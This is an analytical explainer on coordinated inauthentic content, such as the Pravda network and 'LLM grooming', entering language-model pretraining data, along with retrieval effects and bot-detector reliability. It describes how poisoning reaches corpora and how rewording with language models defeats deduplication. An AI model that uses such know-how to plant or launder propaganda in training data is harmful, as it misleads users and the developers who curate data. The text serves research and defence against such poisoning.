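# Coordinated Inauthentic Content in Language Model Pretraining Data

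## What the problem is

Coordinated inauthentic content is text published by accounts or websites that act together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Governments, political campaigners and spammers produce it. Some of it ends up in the huge collections of web pages that companies use to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers usually do not know it is there, and the people who wrote it often had human readers or search engines in mind, not language models. Whether this text changes chatbots' answers is a separate question that is harder to settle.

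### From a Telegram post to a chatbot's answer

In a short video from the spring of 2024, three men in military uniform call Donald Trump a traitor and burn an effigy of him. The earliest copy fact-checkers have found was posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel on 2 May 2024, according to Black Dot Research's *Did Ukrainian soldiers burn an effigy of Trump?* (2025). It carried the logo of a Ukrainian channel whose administrators told Swedish journalists they had never posted it. A Ukrainian government centre said the men were Russian actors in captured uniforms, according to Detector Media's *Ukrainian soldiers allegedly burned an effigy of Trump on video*. Copies reached X the same month, and the Times of India put one on YouTube. France 24 and the Associated Press had debunked the video by December.

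In February 2025, while American aid to Ukraine was in dispute, the clip recirculated as if it were new. Derrick Evans, a West Virginia politician, posted it on X, and his post drew more than 3.8 million views. Mike Lee, a US senator from Utah, shared Evans's post with the words "Not another dime for Ukraine". Evans later added that the video was nine months old. The claim also appeared on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and similar sources.

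Then NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Four repeated the claim as fact and cited Pravda pages, as the company reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). One chatbot cited an article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit in early March, and building a new model takes months, so that chatbot had almost certainly looked the article up on the web rather than learned the story in training.

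The result was also not very stable. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots the same question eight times each that April. Only Grok-2 listed Pravda pages among its sources, in six of its eight answers, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). In the summer of 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots with false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them, but the AI summaries above search results did worse, Huo reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

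### Training and retrieval

A language model works with tokens, pieces of text as short as one character or as long as a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the developer feeds it an enormous body of text, the corpus, and the model tries to predict each token from those before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. Writing $\theta$ for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, pretraining looks for weights that make this sum small:

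$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Phrases and claims that recur in a language model's pretraining corpus tend to become more probable in its output. Most of the text in these corpora comes from the open web. Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped pages, supplies 97% of the documents in the open corpus Dolma 3 and all of the documents in two others, DCLM and FineWeb, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

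Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on example conversations, and usually on judgements of which answers are better, so that it learns to answer questions and to refuse some of them. This stage uses far less text than pretraining, and the developer has much more control over it.

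Retrieval, unlike pretraining, doesn't change the model's weights. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and the software copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input before the model writes its reply. Miller points out in *AI Manipulation* that planting pages for chatbots to find works "without touching the model at all".

People often confuse content a model learned in training with content it retrieves through search. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quotes a journalist who invented a ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put it on a personal website. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the post's title, that speed suggests the chatbots found the page through search, since no company retrains its main model overnight. NewsGuard's Pravda audit similarly confuses the two, first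 referring to chatbots' "retrieved data" and later attributing the effect to the saturation of training data.

The way to fix a false claim depends on whether the chatbot retrieved it or learned it in pretraining. If the chatbot is retrieving a bad page, the company can drop the site from its search results, and the next answer may improve. If the model learned the claim in pretraining, the claim has affected its weights, and Graf and colleagues warn that removing it may require retraining from scratch. The obvious way to check is to switch off web search and ask again, but this is imperfect because a model may agree with a leading question about a claim that was not in its training data.

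A chatbot may look up a page today, and a crawler may collect the same page for next year's training corpus. Pages can also reach models indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents links to the Pravda network on Wikipedia pages, and developers commonly use Wikipedia for training.

Retrieval is weakest in a data void, a topic with so little reliable text that poor sources dominate. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda almost only on narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. They interpret this as a sign of missing coverage more than of successful manipulation. They concede that both explanations can be true, because someone can create a void on purpose.

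### What counts as coordinated and inauthentic

The term comes from Facebook, now Meta, which wanted a rule for removing deceptive networks without judging their opinions. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) targets groups of accounts and pages that work together to deceive others about who they are and what they are doing. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic behaviour*, is narrower because it requires that false identities be central to the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The older definition suits training data better, because a corpus does not record how hard anyone tried to evade a platform's moderators. That definition requires coordination and concealment, but the content need not be false, so a network of fake local newspapers that printed only accurate stories would still qualify.

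Automation is not required either. A bot is an account that software runs wholly or partly, and many bots are honest. One that posts earthquake readings under a name like "Quake Bot" doesn't deceive anyone. Many real people also automate some of their posting. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 3.1 million Twitter users in which accounts that alternated between human-like and bot-like behaviour typically belonged to genuine activists and public figures. Deceptive campaigns can also run without bots. *Ukraine* (Linvill and Warren, 2025) traces a different video, of men in Ukrainian uniforms shooting and burning a mannequin in a Trump shirt, from a new Discord account through Telegram and a Pravda site to influencers on X. One influencer's post there was seen by 12.4 million users within about a day.

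Ordinary spam is meant to get clicks or sales. Gleicher (2020), writing as Facebook's head of security policy, distinguished it in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* from campaigns that hide who is behind them in order to manipulate public debate. No reader mistakes a casino advertisement posted in ten thousand comment sections for ten thousand opinions. But if the casino posts reviews from a thousand invented customers and hides that they are connected, the reviews are coordinated inauthentic content, even though the motive is only money. Motive is also a poor criterion for classifying text in a corpus, because it is seldom clear from scraped text.

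A broadcaster that openly belongs to a government coordinates its output but does not conceal its owner, so its content is not inauthentic. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses the term "state-coordinated media" for news text that a government scripts or selects, whether or not the outlet says so. The term covers both an app that openly teaches Xi Jinping Thought and a commercial newspaper that prints a government script as its own reporting, but only the newspaper's script is inauthentic, because its source is disguised.

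People who sincerely repeat a campaign's claims are not part of the campaign. Someone who believes the effigy video and shares it under their own name is not coordinating with its makers or hiding anything.

A real person who pastes an entire scripted article onto her blog is a sincere repeater if she came across it and liked it, but not if an app sent it to her with a request to post it and she keeps quiet about the app. Kunst and colleagues describe tools of this kind, in which an organizer issues one instruction, AI rewrites it in each participant's style, and verified users post the results. They call this cyborg propaganda. The accounts are genuine, but they hide the central direction. The posts therefore meet the wider definition, which covers accounts that act together and conceal it. They would probably fall outside Meta's narrower definition.

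Her two possible blog posts are the same string of characters on the scraped page, so it helps to distinguish where a text originated from whether the person who posted a given copy belonged to the campaign. A researcher can often establish origin by matching the wording against known scripts, but establishing membership requires account records, which no web corpus includes. The problem is common. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-coordinated text in one corpus were on known government or news domains.

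### Poisoning with and without intent

Strictly, data poisoning means planting harmful text in training data to change how a model behaves. According to the OECD's summary, a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it assumes there is an attacker. Others use the term more loosely, for any change in behaviour that harmful training text causes. Many laboratory studies of poisoning involve a trigger, a phrase that switches on a planted behaviour such as producing gibberish. Most coordinated content has no trigger. It repeats a claim, and the worry is that the model will come to favour that claim whenever the subject comes up.

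"Unintentional" influence on a model can mean that the author did not intend it or that the developer did not, and either can be true without the other. The effigy video was made to influence people, and any effect on a model would be a by-product. The Pravda network's operators optimize their pages for search engines, according to the French agency Viginum, which might be a way to reach people, chatbots or both. NewsGuard infers that chatbots are the target, partly because the sites have so few readers (one had about 955 visitors a month). John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, was explicit about his aim, telling a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Developers can train on deliberately planted text without knowing it. Waight and colleagues call the influence of state media so far "indirect and unintentional",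 where "unintentional" refers to the governments' intent.

The pretraining objective is computed from tokens and model weights, with no term for who wrote a text or why. Identical passages at the same point in a training run therefore produce identical weight updates. An author's intent affects the model only through the text and where it appears. Someone trying to influence models could publish on pages that crawlers visit and test drafts against publicly available filters. A propagandist trying to influence voters would have no reason to do this, but might still get a lot of text into a corpus simply by publishing so much.

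Intent can matter a good deal for detection. An attacker who tests text against a filter will change the text when the filter changes, while a newspaper that prints government scripts for its readers has no reason to. Intent also matters for blame and remedies. Sanctions make sense against a deliberate operation but do nothing about a data void, which needs better sources. Alyukov and colleagues add that alleging manipulation too readily does harm, since Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their own influence to justify their budgets.

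### The five links

For coordinated text to alter an answer through training, it has to get through five links: production, collection, cleaning, learning and expression.

Production is the writing and posting. Collection requires a crawler to fetch the page and a program to extract its plain text. Cleaning is what the developer then does to the raw haul. A blocklist excludes pages from listed web domains, deduplication removes identical or nearly identical text, and a quality classifier, a small model, scores documents so that the developer can drop the low ones. Graf and colleagues write the chance that an attacker's text reaches the finished corpus as a product:

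$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

Here "injectable" means that the attacker can place text on the page. Because the terms multiply, the attack fails if any one of them is near zero. For example, an attacker can buy automated advertisements on a vast number of web pages, but the plain text that the researchers' scraping pipeline extracts does not include the ads' text, so almost none of it would reach a corpus.

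Learning is the change in the weights. It may depend on the poison rate, the share of training tokens that come from the harmful text. In a memorization test, researchers give the model the start of a text and check whether it reproduces the rest, which is evidence that the text was in the training data. A model belief is a measurable preference for one answer over its rivals across differently worded questions. Memorization does not imply belief, since a model might complete a party slogan word for word and still describe the party critically. Expression, the last link, is what the model outputs after post-training in reply to a user's real question.

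Much of the public argument skips links, although evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. NewsGuard moved directly from production to expression when it described the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles of 2024 as now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reasons in the opposite direction, treating answers that echoed the network as a sign that its articles were in the training data. Retrieval could have produced the same answers even if no training corpus contained Pravda text.

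Models can also learn a bias in pretraining but show little of it in their answers. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poison rate of 0.1%, their largest base model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After post-training on clean data, the difference was under 3 points. Waight and colleagues used six studies to link Chinese government scripts to commercial chatbots' answers, and they grant that each study's results have other possible explanations, some more benign.

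## Who produces coordinated text, and how much

Some producers of coordinated text copy the same passages thousands of times, while others reword every post. Developers can remove repeated text from a training corpus far more easily than reworded text.

### Government commenters and paid placements

The best-measured state campaign on social platforms is run by the Chinese government for a mostly Chinese audience. In 2017 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. Their evidence included leaked emails in which employees reported their posts to a district propaganda office. Most of the comments praised the country or changed the subject, and few argued with critics. Kunst and colleagues mention that these commenters, nicknamed the 50 cent party, paraphrase their material rather than copy it.

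Because paraphrasing by hand is slow, campaigns that wanted volume long had to use templates, which left identical posts that software could easily flag. Kunst and colleagues argue that language models remove this trade-off, since a program can reword one instruction thousands of times at almost no cost. They cite leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of political targets and generates content at scale. Researchers who reviewed the documents connected the company to campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. Kunst and colleagues do not say how many posts it produced.

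Commercial networks sell distribution to whoever pays. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites pose as independent news outlets, in Chinese, English and other languages. In 2024 Google said it had blocked more than a thousand of these sites from its news products since 2022. Much of their content is relabeled Chinese state media. The same domains also carry paid press releases, some from ordinary advertisers and one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). The firms appear to do this for income.

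Engagement farms often have no message. In 2024, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Some pages sent their followers to websites full of advertisements, and others tried to sell products that did not exist. Pages like these can attract huge numbers of views while adding little text to the web, often just a caption.

### The Pravda network

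The Pravda network, by contrast, publishes a great deal of text but has hardly any direct readers. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 websites on shared infrastructure, which the operators built up over a decade. The oldest 147, created from 2013 onwards, covered Russian and Ukrainian localities and ran a lot of harmless news about sports and festivals. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Ukrainian towns, several of them near the front. In June 2023 they launched five "pravda" sites, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English, for countries that supported Ukraine.

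All of these sites use software to copy posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and to translate them where necessary. The translation can be poor. One French article, copied from the Russian state agency TASS, gave the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". Between 23 June and 19 September 2023, the five new sites published 152,464 articles, or about 340 per site per day.

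TASS was also the most-cited news outlet in a later dataset, with 136,000 articles, followed by RIA Novosti, another state agency, with 99,000. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* found that a single French-language Telegram channel, @Vbachir, accounted for another 53,600. The sites also copy one another. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, found identical English articles on the pages aimed at North Korea and Syria.

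The Pravda network kept growing after it was exposed. Within weeks, EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* reported that it had expanded to more of Europe. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) reported that the network spread to Africa and Asia during 2024, and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025.

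Counts of the sites vary because the operators keep moving them to new addresses and redirecting the old ones. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project counted 182 domains and subdomains but only 97 distinct sites.

### Where the 3.6 million figure comes from

The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is a projection from a small sample taken in early 2025. Nobody had counted the 2024 articles. NewsGuard used the figure, Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported it as the number published "last year", and the Alliance for Securing Democracy repeated it.

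The sample appears in American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The researchers picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours, in late January or early February 2025. They found 2,134 articles, an average of 213.4 per site. Scaling this up to all the sites and a full year gives

$$213.4 \times 97 \times \frac{365}{2} \approx 3.8 \text{ million}.$$

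The researchers reported a slightly lower total, "more than 3.6 million articles per year", apparently because they multiplied by 95 sites instead of 97.

That slip barely affects the estimate, which depends heavily on which ten sites were sampled. The Serbian-language site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles, while the site for Guinea-Bissau published three. The sample also happened to exclude the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The researchers therefore warned that their estimate was probably too low.

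*Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) gives a much fuller count. The Finnish company CheckFirst went back through every site's archive and collected 15,046,455 articles published between June 2023 and 28 October 2026, on 88 websites in 47 languages. Of these, 6.8 million date from 2025 and 5.2 million from 2026, which leaves about 3 million from June 2023 to December 2024.

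The widely cited figure is therefore probably too high for 2024 and far too low for 2025. CheckFirst removed possible duplicates and may have missed sites that have since disappeared, so the true total for 2024 could be somewhat higher than its data imply. The new count suggests output has levelled off, at about 18,600 articles a day in 2025 and 17,300 so far in 2026.

### Are machines the intended readers?

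Few people visit the sites directly. According to VIGINUM, the five "pravda" sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. The newer US site had 955 visits in December 2024, which lasted 29 seconds on average. The American Sunlight Project also checked 67 Telegram channels that the sites promoted. Half of them had eight subscribers or fewer. The network's 12 working X accounts had a median of 20 followers and all followed one another.

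The American Sunlight Project inferred from this that the network's most likely audience is search engine crawlers and the programs that collect text for language models. It called the deliberate seeding of text for models "LLM grooming". The design of the sites supports the inference about their audience. They have no search function, photos overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails. Russia's state broadcaster RT, which wants human readers, runs a much better website. The Pravda operators also seem to make little effort to attract human readers, but they put the same article at many addresses, where crawlers can find it repeatedly.

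DFRLab went further in 2026 and called the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the responses of certain models. It noted that the English site has a sitemap, a directory of its pages that makes them easy for crawlers to collect in bulk.

A sitemap is ordinary search engine optimization, though, and search crawlers help human readers find pages. VIGINUM found that the French site ranked poorly in general Google searches such as "France Ukraine" but could reach the top for narrow ones such as "leader palestine syndicate". An operator would do the same things whether the aim was to help people find the pages through Google or to get the pages into a training corpus.

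The timing is weaker evidence than it looks that the network was built with chatbots in mind, because its business model predates ChatGPT. The American Sunlight Project notes that the operators created the network in February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but that date applies only to the "pravda" sites. The operators had begun building sites for Ukrainian towns on nearly the same template in April 2022, and VIGINUM says those sites ran on the same logic of mass copying.

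Direct visits also understate how many people see the material. *Link by link* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found 919 outside websites that had linked to Pravda articles within a year. The institute reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites and judged that 81% treated the Pravda article as credible. They included pages at The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Such links bring the claims to new readers and can raise the Pravda articles in search results. This is a plausible reason to publish in bulk even if no model trains on the text.

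Word-for-word copying would be an odd choice for someone whose main aim was to influence training data, since deduplication can reduce a thousand copies to one. The American Sunlight Project acknowledges that it does not know how consistently developers deduplicate their data. The network may be badly designed simply because that was cheaper, and a contractor paid by volume might build much the same one.

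The American Sunlight Project also offered two other motives, saturating the web and making claims more believable through repetition, and said that all three could operate together. Later accounts were often less cautious. Andreyeva's *Taming the Machines*, for example, presents tainting training datasets as the network's primary purpose. The operators probably want crawlers to find their pages, but the evidence doesn't show whether they care more about search engines or language models. An internal plan could settle the question, but the reports on Pravda cite none.

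Such plans do exist for another Russian operator. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, describe 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, British and EU sanctions. The files propose Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to influence both search engines and chatbots. According to a planning document on Germany, 200,000 web pages had been created, and the goal was "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. The files are good evidence of what one contractor wanted, or at least of what it thought its clients would pay for. They are not evidence that the plan worked, and they reveal little about TigerWeb's motives.

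### What platforms remove

Platforms publish figures on fake accounts, but these are a poor guide to how much coordinated text exists. Meta estimated that about 3% of Facebook's monthly active users in the first quarter of 2025 were fake, and it took action against roughly a billion fake accounts in the same quarter. The two figures are compatible because Meta catches most fake accounts soon after registration, often before they have posted anything. A rise in removals could mean more abuse, better detection, or a single spammer using a new script.

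Covert influence networks are a tiny part of that total. Meta reported removing three that quarter, from China, Iran and Romania. The Romanian network was the largest, with 658 Facebook accounts. Commercial abuse involves far more accounts. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated large content producers in the first half of the year, and had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam and fake engagement.

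Removing social media accounts does little to stop websites. By early 2025, 29 of the 41 X accounts that the American Sunlight Project found on Pravda homepages no longer worked, many because X had suspended them. The websites kept publishing pages that any crawler could collect. Takedowns also don't delete copies of posts that were scraped before the accounts disappeared. Outside researchers use bot detectors to estimate what platforms miss, but the detectors also make errors.

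### Campaigns that write with language models

Some campaigns write their posts with commercial chatbots, so AI companies can see part of the production process that platforms cannot. In April 2025 Anthropic described a company that sold political influence to several clients and used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. It used Claude to write comments in each persona's voice and to choose when an account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral.

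OpenAI's June 2025 report described an operation, probably from China, that wrote both posts and the replies to them, so that one operator could stage a conversation. By October 2025, the company had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since early 2024, a count that also includes scams and hacking. OpenAI can't see campaigns that run freely downloadable models on their own computers, so its reports give examples but can't measure the total amount of coordinated text.

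Election campaigners can buy tools for cyborg propaganda. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting on one of them, LogiVote, which has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They treat other companies' marketing claims only as evidence of what the products are meant to do, since an advertisement doesn't show that anyone used the product.

Governments have also begun paying for AI-written text meant for chatbots. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) reports on an Israeli-funded think tank that publishes AI-written essays for chatbots to pick up. The immediate target appears to be retrieval. The essays are anonymous, though the group maintains that it is clear who is accountable for them. *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026) cites Politico's estimate that Israel has spent at least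 $100 million since 2023 on influencing opinion in the United States, though only some of that money went to text for chatbots.

### Accounts, posts, views and tokens

The share of accounts that are fake can be very different from the share of text that is fake. Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts, and one campaign controls 50 of them, or five percent. Each campaign account posts 40 times a day, and each ordinary account posts twice. The campaign's posts average 20 tokens and three views each, while ordinary posts average 40 tokens and 150 views. All of the campaign's posts are copies of 100 messages.

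| Daily measure | Campaign | Ordinary users | Campaign's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accounts | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Posts | 2,000 | 1,900 | 51% |
| Views | 6,000 | 285,000 | 2% |
| Tokens | 40,000 | 76,000 | 34% |
| Tokens after removing copies | 2,000 | 76,000 | 3% |

The campaign runs 5% of the forum's accounts and writes half of its posts, but those posts get only 2% of views. A platform concerned about its users would consider this a minor problem. A developer who scraped the forum, however, would get a dataset in which the campaign wrote 34% of the text, because a crawler collects posts regardless of how many people read them. Deduplication would cut that share to 3%, but it might remove almost nothing if the campaign used a language model to reword every post.

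Output can be just as uneven in real networks. The five largest of the 88 Pravda sites (under 6%) published roughly two-fifths of the 15 million articles in CheckFirst's data.

The forum is also only a small part of a corpus. If it supplied 1% of all training tokens, the campaign's poison rate would be about 0.34%, or 0.03% after deduplication. The Pravda network looks small on this scale too. Assume that its articles average 300 tokens and that all 15 million ended up in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They would make up

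$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000 \times 300}{15{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

of the text, and in practice crawlers have collected only some of the pages. The average hides large differences between topics, however. Pravda articles are a negligible share of everything written about Donald Trump, but they could be a large share of everything written about whether Azov fighters burned his effigy.

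## How reliable bot detectors are

Researchers outside the platforms seldom know who runs an account, so most published figures on the number of bots come from detectors, programs that use an account's public data to estimate whether software controls it. Detectors score very well on the datasets researchers usually test them on, but much worse on accounts from other sources, sometimes no better than chance.

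### From an account to a label

A detector describes each account with features, which are mostly numbers. Some come from the profile, such as the account's age and follower count. Others come from the text of its posts, their timing (such as the gaps between them) and the account's position in the network of who follows whom. A learning algorithm uses thousands of accounts that people have labelled to find combinations of features that separate bots from humans. The detector can then give a new account a score. Whoever uses the detector picks a threshold and counts every account above it as a bot.

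Botometer, built at Indiana University to detect bots on Twitter, is the detector that social scientists have used most. Its early versions computed more than 1,000 features per account and fed them to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify the account as a bot or not. The score was the share of trees that classified it as a bot. *Social Bots* (2023), by Botometer's developers Yang, Varol and colleagues, explains that many users misread a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the account was a bot. Later versions displayed the score on a scale from zero to five and added a second number that does estimate this probability, assuming that 15% of all accounts are bots.

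The usual measure of a detector's quality is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging an account or on how common bots are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors. For the same reason, a researcher can't tell from a high AUC how many of the flagged accounts are really bots.

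### Single bots and coordinated groups

Botometer scores accounts one at a time, but Yang and colleagues point out that coordinated accounts often look normal when inspected individually. A campaign that employs people can get past Botometer because each of its accounts behaves like a person. Coordination detectors look for groups instead. They compare every pair of accounts on a measure of similarity their designers choose, such as how often both share the same link within a minute, and cluster the accounts that are unusually alike. This requires no labelled examples.

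Finding groups is more relevant to coordinated inauthentic content, but similarity isn't very firm evidence of coordination and is no evidence of concealment. Football fans, for example, also post in the same minute when their team scores. Researchers again have to choose the threshold. Measuring the error rate would require both confirmed campaigns and innocent groups that happen to act alike. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that testing detectors on randomly sampled humans overstates their performance. It recommends comparing bots with "active-benign" users, people who post as often as bots but show no signs of coordination.

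### What the standard datasets measure

To find out how hard the standard tests are, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) trained shallow decision trees, which use at most four yes/no questions in a row, and compared them with the best published system for each dataset (*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*). They then trained larger models on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. The last column of the table gives the balanced accuracy of that second test, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that the model classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

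| Dataset | Questions in a row | Accuracy of simple tree | Accuracy of best system | Balanced accuracy when left out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

Checking whether an account has ever tweeted the word "earthquake" is almost enough to tell bots from humans in cresci-2017, because the human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter and had all used the word. In caverlee-2011, the account's creation date is a strong clue. The spam accounts were collected over about eight months, and few spam accounts survive for long, so nearly all of them were new. In both cases the decision tree has learned how the dataset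 was assembled, and a more complex system could get its high score in the same way.

The left-out test supports this reading. Balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.57 on six of its ten datasets. The datasets with better results mostly shared accounts or a research team with the training data. Hays and colleagues gave the models only a few features in this test, such as follower and tweet counts, and the models reached only 0.71 to 0.83 even on familiar data. A full detector might perform somewhat better.

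Adding more datasets of the same kind is unlikely to fix the problem. Hays and colleagues trained a simple decision tree on spam bots from seven datasets, and it predicted which dataset a bot came from with 97% accuracy. Each dataset apparently covers a different, narrow range of spam bot behavior.

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) tried to build a more varied test in *TwiBot-20*. They started from 40 Twitter accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sports and traced outward through their followers and friends. Botometer classified 96% of accounts correctly on the older cresci-2017 dataset but only 56% on the new one. Bots make up about 56% of the new dataset's labelled accounts, so calling every account a bot would have been about as accurate. The best of the eight systems they tested classified 82% correctly.

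Feng and colleagues concluded that bots had evolved to evade detection. That may be part of the explanation, but their labels are also questionable. They gave crowdworkers a list of supposed bot traits, such as unoriginal tweets, and automatically counted as human every account that Twitter had verified. Hays and colleagues scored 82% on this dataset by checking only whether an account was verified.

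### Rare bots and false alarms

Test datasets often contain about as many bots as humans, but bots are probably a small minority on a real platform. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots and that a detector correctly classifies 90% of bots and 90% of humans. It flags 45 bots and 95 of the 950 humans. The 140 flagged accounts are 14% of the total, when the true share of bots is 5%, and only about a third of them are bots.

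A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this. Let $p$ be the true share of bots, $s$ the share of bots that the detector flags and $f$ the share of humans that it flags by mistake. The share of all accounts it flags is

$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

In the example, $(0.14 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.05$, which is the true share. Epidemiologists correct disease surveys for imperfect tests in the same way.

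The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Suppose a researcher finds 14% of accounts flagged and is sure that the detector catches 90% of bots, but is unsure how often it flags humans. If it flags 5% of humans, the true share of bots is 10.6%. If it flags 14%, there are no bots. At 20%, the formula returns a negative number, which shows that one of the inputs is wrong.

Botometer's error rates have varied widely between groups of accounts and over time. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, reported tests on accounts of known people and organizations. In 2019, Botometer flagged as bots 10.5% of NASA-related accounts, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It flagged 47% of members of the US Congress in April 2018 but only 0.4% in May 2019, possibly because its developers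 had since added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. It also missed 60.7% of the openly automated accounts listed on the site Botwiki.

No single value of $f$ fits all these groups, so a researcher needs to estimate it for the population under study by labelling a random sample of its accounts by hand. Hand labels have errors too. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are biased towards seeing bots in accounts whose opinions they dislike.

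Gallwitz and Kreil go further and call the whole method circular. They argue that a detector's best threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what researchers want to measure. This is a fair objection to studies that simply count flagged accounts, but it doesn't invalidate the corrected estimate, which works at any threshold that separates bots from other accounts to some degree, if researchers have measured $s$ and $f$ on the right accounts. Few of the studies that Gallwitz and Kreil criticize had made those measurements.

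### The dispute over Botometer

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019 for *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. They chose mostly easy cases, namely German and American politicians and openly labelled bots, and added an older dataset from Botometer's developers. Botometer's AUC was 0.85 overall, compared with 0.94 in the developers' earlier paper. It was 0.93 for telling American politicians from bots, but only 0.77 for German politicians.

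They then reweighted the data so that 15% of accounts were bots and applied a strict threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had used. Of the flagged accounts, 59% were bots, and the detector missed about 80% of all bots. When the human accounts were the German politicians, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots. The scores also changed over the three months, and 27% of the openly labelled, mostly English-language bots were above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

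Keller and Klinger estimated that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same threshold, they got 51.8%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts, evenly spaced through the ranked list, and judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough to give an account a bot score near the maximum.

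Gallwitz and Kreil's other sample came from Dunn and colleagues, who had flagged 197,971 accounts that tweeted about vaccines and, unusually, shared the list. They could examine 121 of these accounts and found that 116 were human, including a paediatric nurse practitioner and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five used some harmless automation, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs.

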